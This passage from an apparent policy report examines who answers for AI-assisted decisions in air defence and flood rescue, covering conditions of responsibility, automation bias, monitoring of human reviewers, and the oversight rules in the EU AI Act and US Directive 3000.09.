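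The commander could find out which kind of crisis he is preparing for by running recorded and simulated emergencies that are new to both the software and the officers. He would compare how the software performs alone and with an officer under the real deadline, counting both the errors she caught and the correct warnings she rejected.

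## What does ethical design require, and who answers for the outcome?

It is fair to hold someone responsible for an AI-assisted decision only to the extent that she had the knowledge and time to judge it, the authority to refuse, and a workable alternative. If any of these was missing, much of the responsibility belongs to the people who set up the decision that way. European and American rules call for some of these conditions, but neither set specifies how much time a reviewer must have.

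### Four conditions of responsibility

Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually held that responsibility depends on knowledge and control. When a person works with a fast machine, their control depends on having time, authority and an alternative. Suppose the duty officer accepts the machine's "hostile" label for an airliner with a faulty transponder, and people die.

To judge the label, she needed to know something about both the track and the software. If the screen showed only a label, and nobody had told her that the software mislabels aircraft with faulty transponders, she had little reason to doubt the label.

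Suppose that comparing the track with the list of civil flights takes 25 seconds, and calling the aircraft by radio and waiting for an answer takes 50. Together, the checks take 75 seconds, and she had 60. An inquiry can fairly ask why she didn't check the list, but not why she didn't do both.

Even if the rulebook lets her reject any recommendation, her authority is weakened if every rejection leads to an awkward interview and no acceptance ever does. She also needs a real alternative, such as having the post keep tracking the aircraft or ask a neighbouring post for its radar picture. If all she can do is let a possible attacker through, she has to choose between two potential disasters.

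| Condition | Evidence that she had it | Who answers if it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | She could see the flight list and had practised on the software's known errors | Developers who hid the errors, or a commander who didn't train her |
| Time | Officers finish the required checks within 60 seconds in exercises | Whoever set the deadline or the number of staff |
| Authority | Officers have rejected recommendations without penalty | Headquarters |
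| Alternative | The post has a tested procedure for disputed tracks | Whoever wrote the procedures |

A missing condition usually reduces her responsibility without removing it. She may also be responsible for the condition being missing, for example if she had hidden the flight list because it cluttered her screen. Likewise, if her commander learned in March that the checks take 75 seconds and kept the 60-second limit, he shares responsibility for a decision made in June while he was asleep.

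Hindsight makes such cases hard to judge, because everyone at the inquiry knows that the aircraft was an airliner. The post could show the same track to 20 equally trained officers who haven't heard about the accident and give them the same deadline. If 16 of them accept the wrong label, the post's arrangements are probably mainly at fault, but if only two do, her conduct needs more explanation.

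Blame, explanation and compensation are also separate. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn of an accountability gap in which legal and moral responsibility do not coincide. A court might hold the officer liable because she pressed the button, although most of the moral fault lay with people who were not present. A government can compensate the victims' families before blame is settled, and it can ask the officer to explain her actions without assuming that she was at fault.

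### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that a person in a complex automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. When the whole system malfunctions, the operator bears most of the moral and legal responsibility, whether or not anybody intended this. Whereas a car's crumple zone protects people, this arrangement protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

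The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* applies Elish's idea to people who approve AI output. If the designers did nothing about the machine's speed or people's tendency to trust it, blaming whoever made the last decision may be unfair. It may also leave the cause in place, since the post could dismiss the duty officer and give her successor the same screen and the same 60 seconds.

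Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) observe in *Integrators at War*, a paper on AI advice about whether to go to war, that people usually blame failures on "design faults" or "user error". This overlooks the integrators, who fit a system into an organisation and explain developers and users to each other. At the air-defence post, they might have installed the software without connecting it to the list of civil flights. The developers built what the contract described, and the officer used the screen in front of her, so neither had reason to notice that the list was missing.

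Before the Japanese navy's defeat at Midway in 1942, American codebreakers identified the target partly because the Japanese kept using the same codeword for it. Müller and colleagues attribute this to poor training of the people who used the codes. That failure eventually became clear. But if leaders follow advice to start a war, nobody can find out what would have happened had they ignored it, so there may never be a proven mistake for anyone to answer for.

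The evidence is mixed on whether a named person takes more care. Accountability helped some students in a simulated combat task but made no significant difference to airline pilots. A stronger argument for naming someone is that otherwise nobody might act. At one of the Italian utilities, no unit was accountable when its AI sent out too few people in a flood.

Both sides can be right, because naming a responsible person can lead her to take more care only if she is able to. For example, developers remain fully accountable for AI-generated code under a Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. They must also treat the code as unverified and test it about as rigorously as code that people write. Developers can usually run those tests before anyone depends on the result. The duty officer can't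 test a label before the aircraft arrives, so the same rule would be much harder for her to meet.

Blame can also distort her judgement. If inquiries follow only wrongful engagements, she will protect herself by rejecting doubtful warnings, including correct ones, and if officers who followed the software always escape criticism, she will accept every warning. The post should review a sample of both accepted and rejected warnings. It should also name who is responsible for earlier choices, such as the deadline, the data feeds and the approval of each update.

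### Principles for AI in a crisis

The example so far has involved one officer and one machine, like most research on automation. Comes argued in 2024 that crises are different because fire crews, police, hospitals and volunteers all make decisions at once, in roles that keep changing. The argument leads to three aims for crisis AI: human control across all these groups, respect for core humanitarian principles, and design for the most vulnerable. Suppose a city uses software to decide where to send rescue boats in a flood.

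An override button on one desk is not enough to control a system used across a network. If volunteers have already evacuated a care home, a police officer must be able to record that in the software, and the boat crews must see the change. The software should show who can alter each assignment and transfer that authority when shifts change. It should also revisit its early assessments, since research on crises suggests that people often fail to correct a biased first decision.

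Some control moves to the people who write the rules. If the software sends boats automatically once the water reaches a certain level, whoever chose the level made part of the decision months earlier. That person should answer for that part, even though the crisis staff gave the final orders.

The humanitarian principles are humanity (relieving suffering wherever it occurs), neutrality (not taking sides), impartiality (helping according to need alone) and independence (acting free of political and other interests). To apply impartiality, the city has to state what the software should maximise. For example, a boat might be able to collect either 40 people in an hour from a block of flats, where each has a 1 per cent chance of dying without rescue, or 10 from a care home, where the chance is 20 per cent.

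expected deaths prevented at the flats = 40 × 0.01 = 0.4

expected deaths prevented at the care home = 10 × 0.20 = 2

Software designed to maximize the number of people rescued would send the boat to the flats, but if it were designed to maximize the number of lives saved, it would send the boat to the care home. It could predict water levels very accurately with either goal. An operator who overrode the choice of the flats would be disagreeing with the software's goal, so a manager shouldn't record the override as a failure to trust good advice.

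People's goals may also shift under stress. Comes cites an experiment in which time pressure made people prefer more equal solutions to more efficient ones. Software with fixed weights would not make that shift. The city therefore has to decide beforehand which principle takes priority and what it is willing to give up. For instance, it might give a boat crew only a one-line reason during the flood and give auditors the full record afterwards.

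Designing for the most vulnerable people starts with accounting for missing data. If the software finds people through mobile phones and social media, an area where few residents have phones appears to need little help. A map that marks such areas as "no information" instead of "no requests" would give the city a reason to send someone to check. Residents who may depend on rescue would also help the city decide what the software measures, whose interests it counts and how it weighs conflicting wishes. After a flood, the city would compare how many people in each group the software had missed.

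Nobody has tested these three aims together in a working system. They come from a research agenda, according to which principles such as humanity and solidarity don't yet exist in a form that software can apply. The agenda recommends using simulation games to study safely how people act with AI in a crisis. A simulated flood could test whether "no information" leads crews to find more people or only sends boats away from known emergencies.

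### Watching the reviewers

Monitoring reviewers protects people such as airline passengers, who can't choose the duty officer or check whether she is tired. But Mitchell and colleagues are right to call the practice workplace surveillance, and the officer can hardly refuse it without risking her job. Planted test cases also require deceiving her, since they work only if she doesn't know which tracks are real.

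Pooling the results removes part of the conflict. Twenty planted errors are too few to judge one officer reliably, so disciplining her for a low score would be unfair. If 20 officers each see 20 planted errors, the post has 400 results. With a true catch rate of 80 per cent, the pooled figure would usually fall between 76 and 84 per cent, which is precise enough to show whether the post's routines are working. Headquarters can use that figure without knowing anyone's name.

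The officer still needs her own results to learn from them. The post could show them to her immediately and delete the names after a few weeks. It could tell staff in advance that tests will happen, though not when, and exclude the scores from decisions about pay and promotion. It has to make an exception for danger, because a commander who sees an officer miss nearly every test can't leave her at the screen until her shift ends. He can send her to rest and retrain without treating the missed tests as misconduct.

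The measure should also be no more intrusive than the purpose requires. Review times and responses to planted errors come from work the officer does anyway. A sensor that reads her brain activity, like those in the air traffic control prototype CODA, collects much more about her, so the post should first show that the sensor predicts missed errors better than the simpler measures.

### Delay and the people who wait

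A check that slows every response moves some of the risk to other people. The break-even rule adds up the harm from delay but doesn't show who bears it. If an ambulance centre adds a 30-second check to each of 40 decisions an hour, the checks take up 20 minutes of a dispatcher's time in that hour, so callers at the back of the queue wait longer and face more risk.

Callers harmed by waiting are easy to forget. A family can point to a wrong decision by the software, but the relatives of someone who died waiting may never learn that a check caused the wait. Inquiries will therefore tend to favour more checks unless the centre records waiting times and their consequences as carefully as it records errors.

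Rules meant to prevent delay can make officials too willing to approve. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a Pentagon memo of September 2026 on approving counter-drone equipment for use. The memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. It also gives each approval hurdle a responsible owner and a deadline, so it's clear who answers for a hold-up. But a rejection must include a signed explanation, and if an approval doesn't need one, the extra work gives busy officials a reason to approve.

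Comes asks whether a crisis could justify relaxing accountability to relieve suffering. When a decision can't wait, an organisation could postpone the review instead of dropping it. For example, an ambulance leaves at once, the system stores what the dispatcher saw, and someone reviews the case the next day. Delaying the review is reasonable when the likely mistake is an unnecessary journey, but it is hard to justify when the decision is whether to fire at an unidentified aircraft, because a later review cannot undo the passengers' deaths.

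### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't protect the duty officer. It does cover software that ranks emergency calls, dispatches ambulances or sorts emergency patients. AI that monitors and evaluates workers is also high-risk, so a program built to detect tired dispatchers would need human oversight too.

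Article 14 applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. They must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, with oversight proportionate to its risks, its autonomy and the setting. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which few other laws name.

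Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, monitor how the system performs, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them.

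Together the articles cover knowledge and authority well, and the stop function provides part of an alternative, but neither article sets a minimum time for review. A dispatcher with ten seconds for each case could argue that such oversight isn't "effective", but she would have to rely on that general word.

The duty on automation bias is also modest. The Berlin experiments showed that awareness doesn't necessarily change behaviour. A provider could do more by supplying practice cases in which the software is wrong.

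The Act requires two people to verify a result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, so an ambulance dispatcher doesn't need a second person's confirmation. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Requiring separate checks is useful, but the two people may use the same evidence.

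None of these duties applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, including emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices.

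### The US directive on autonomy in weapons

American policy leaves more to judgement. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define an appropriate level. It also does not always require a person to approve each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel who wrongly said in 2021 that the policy then in force required this approval.

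Several of the directive's rules would help the duty officer. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface easily, including which actions the system will take and which they must take themselves. The system must report its status clearly and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testing must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. The directive also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

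Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. Her post would probably not need this review, because weapons that engage only what an operator has selected are exempt. Another exemption covers supervised autonomous systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects such as missiles. People have the least time to intervene in these cases. The exemption makes military sense, but it means testing and training must provide most of the protection.

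The directive doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, so it wouldn't cover a chatbot that contributed to an attack by misreading a ship's cargo. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that treating the software-driven chain from detection to attack as a weapon system would require a new definition.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. The memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties, but it gives nobody a right to enforce its terms in court.

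Critics want firmer rules. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to concerns about accountability. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual US defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. Military planning may be moving the other way. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that revised targeting doctrine envisages AI starting actions while people monitor it.

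### Why a duty to oversee is not evidence of oversight

Organisations may not carry out the duty. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's six tenets for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not binding rules, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate a reliable rate for the whole department.

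The same report found that the division helping to teach staff about the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. An official there can be formally responsible for a task that three people cannot do, much like an officer whose deadline comes before she can finish her checks.

Even full compliance would prove only that the arrangements exist, and they also existed when Patriot operators confirmed the wrong targets. An inspector can verify the middle column of the table below from documents, but verifying the right-hand column requires cases with known correct answers.

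| Duty | Evidence of compliance | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of automation bias | Course attendance | Trained staff reject more wrong advice than similar untrained staff, without rejecting more right advice |
| Power to override | A working button | Staff override wrong advice before the deadline |
| Competent overseer | A certificate | The overseer judges recorded cases well without the software |
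| Verification by two people | Two signatures | Fewer false matches get past two people than past one |

The difference matters most after an accident, when the organisation can present the certificate, the button and the officer's signature as evidence that she was in control. These were meant to guarantee human oversight, but they can be used against her unless the organisation must also show how often officers at her post catch the software's errors within 60 seconds.
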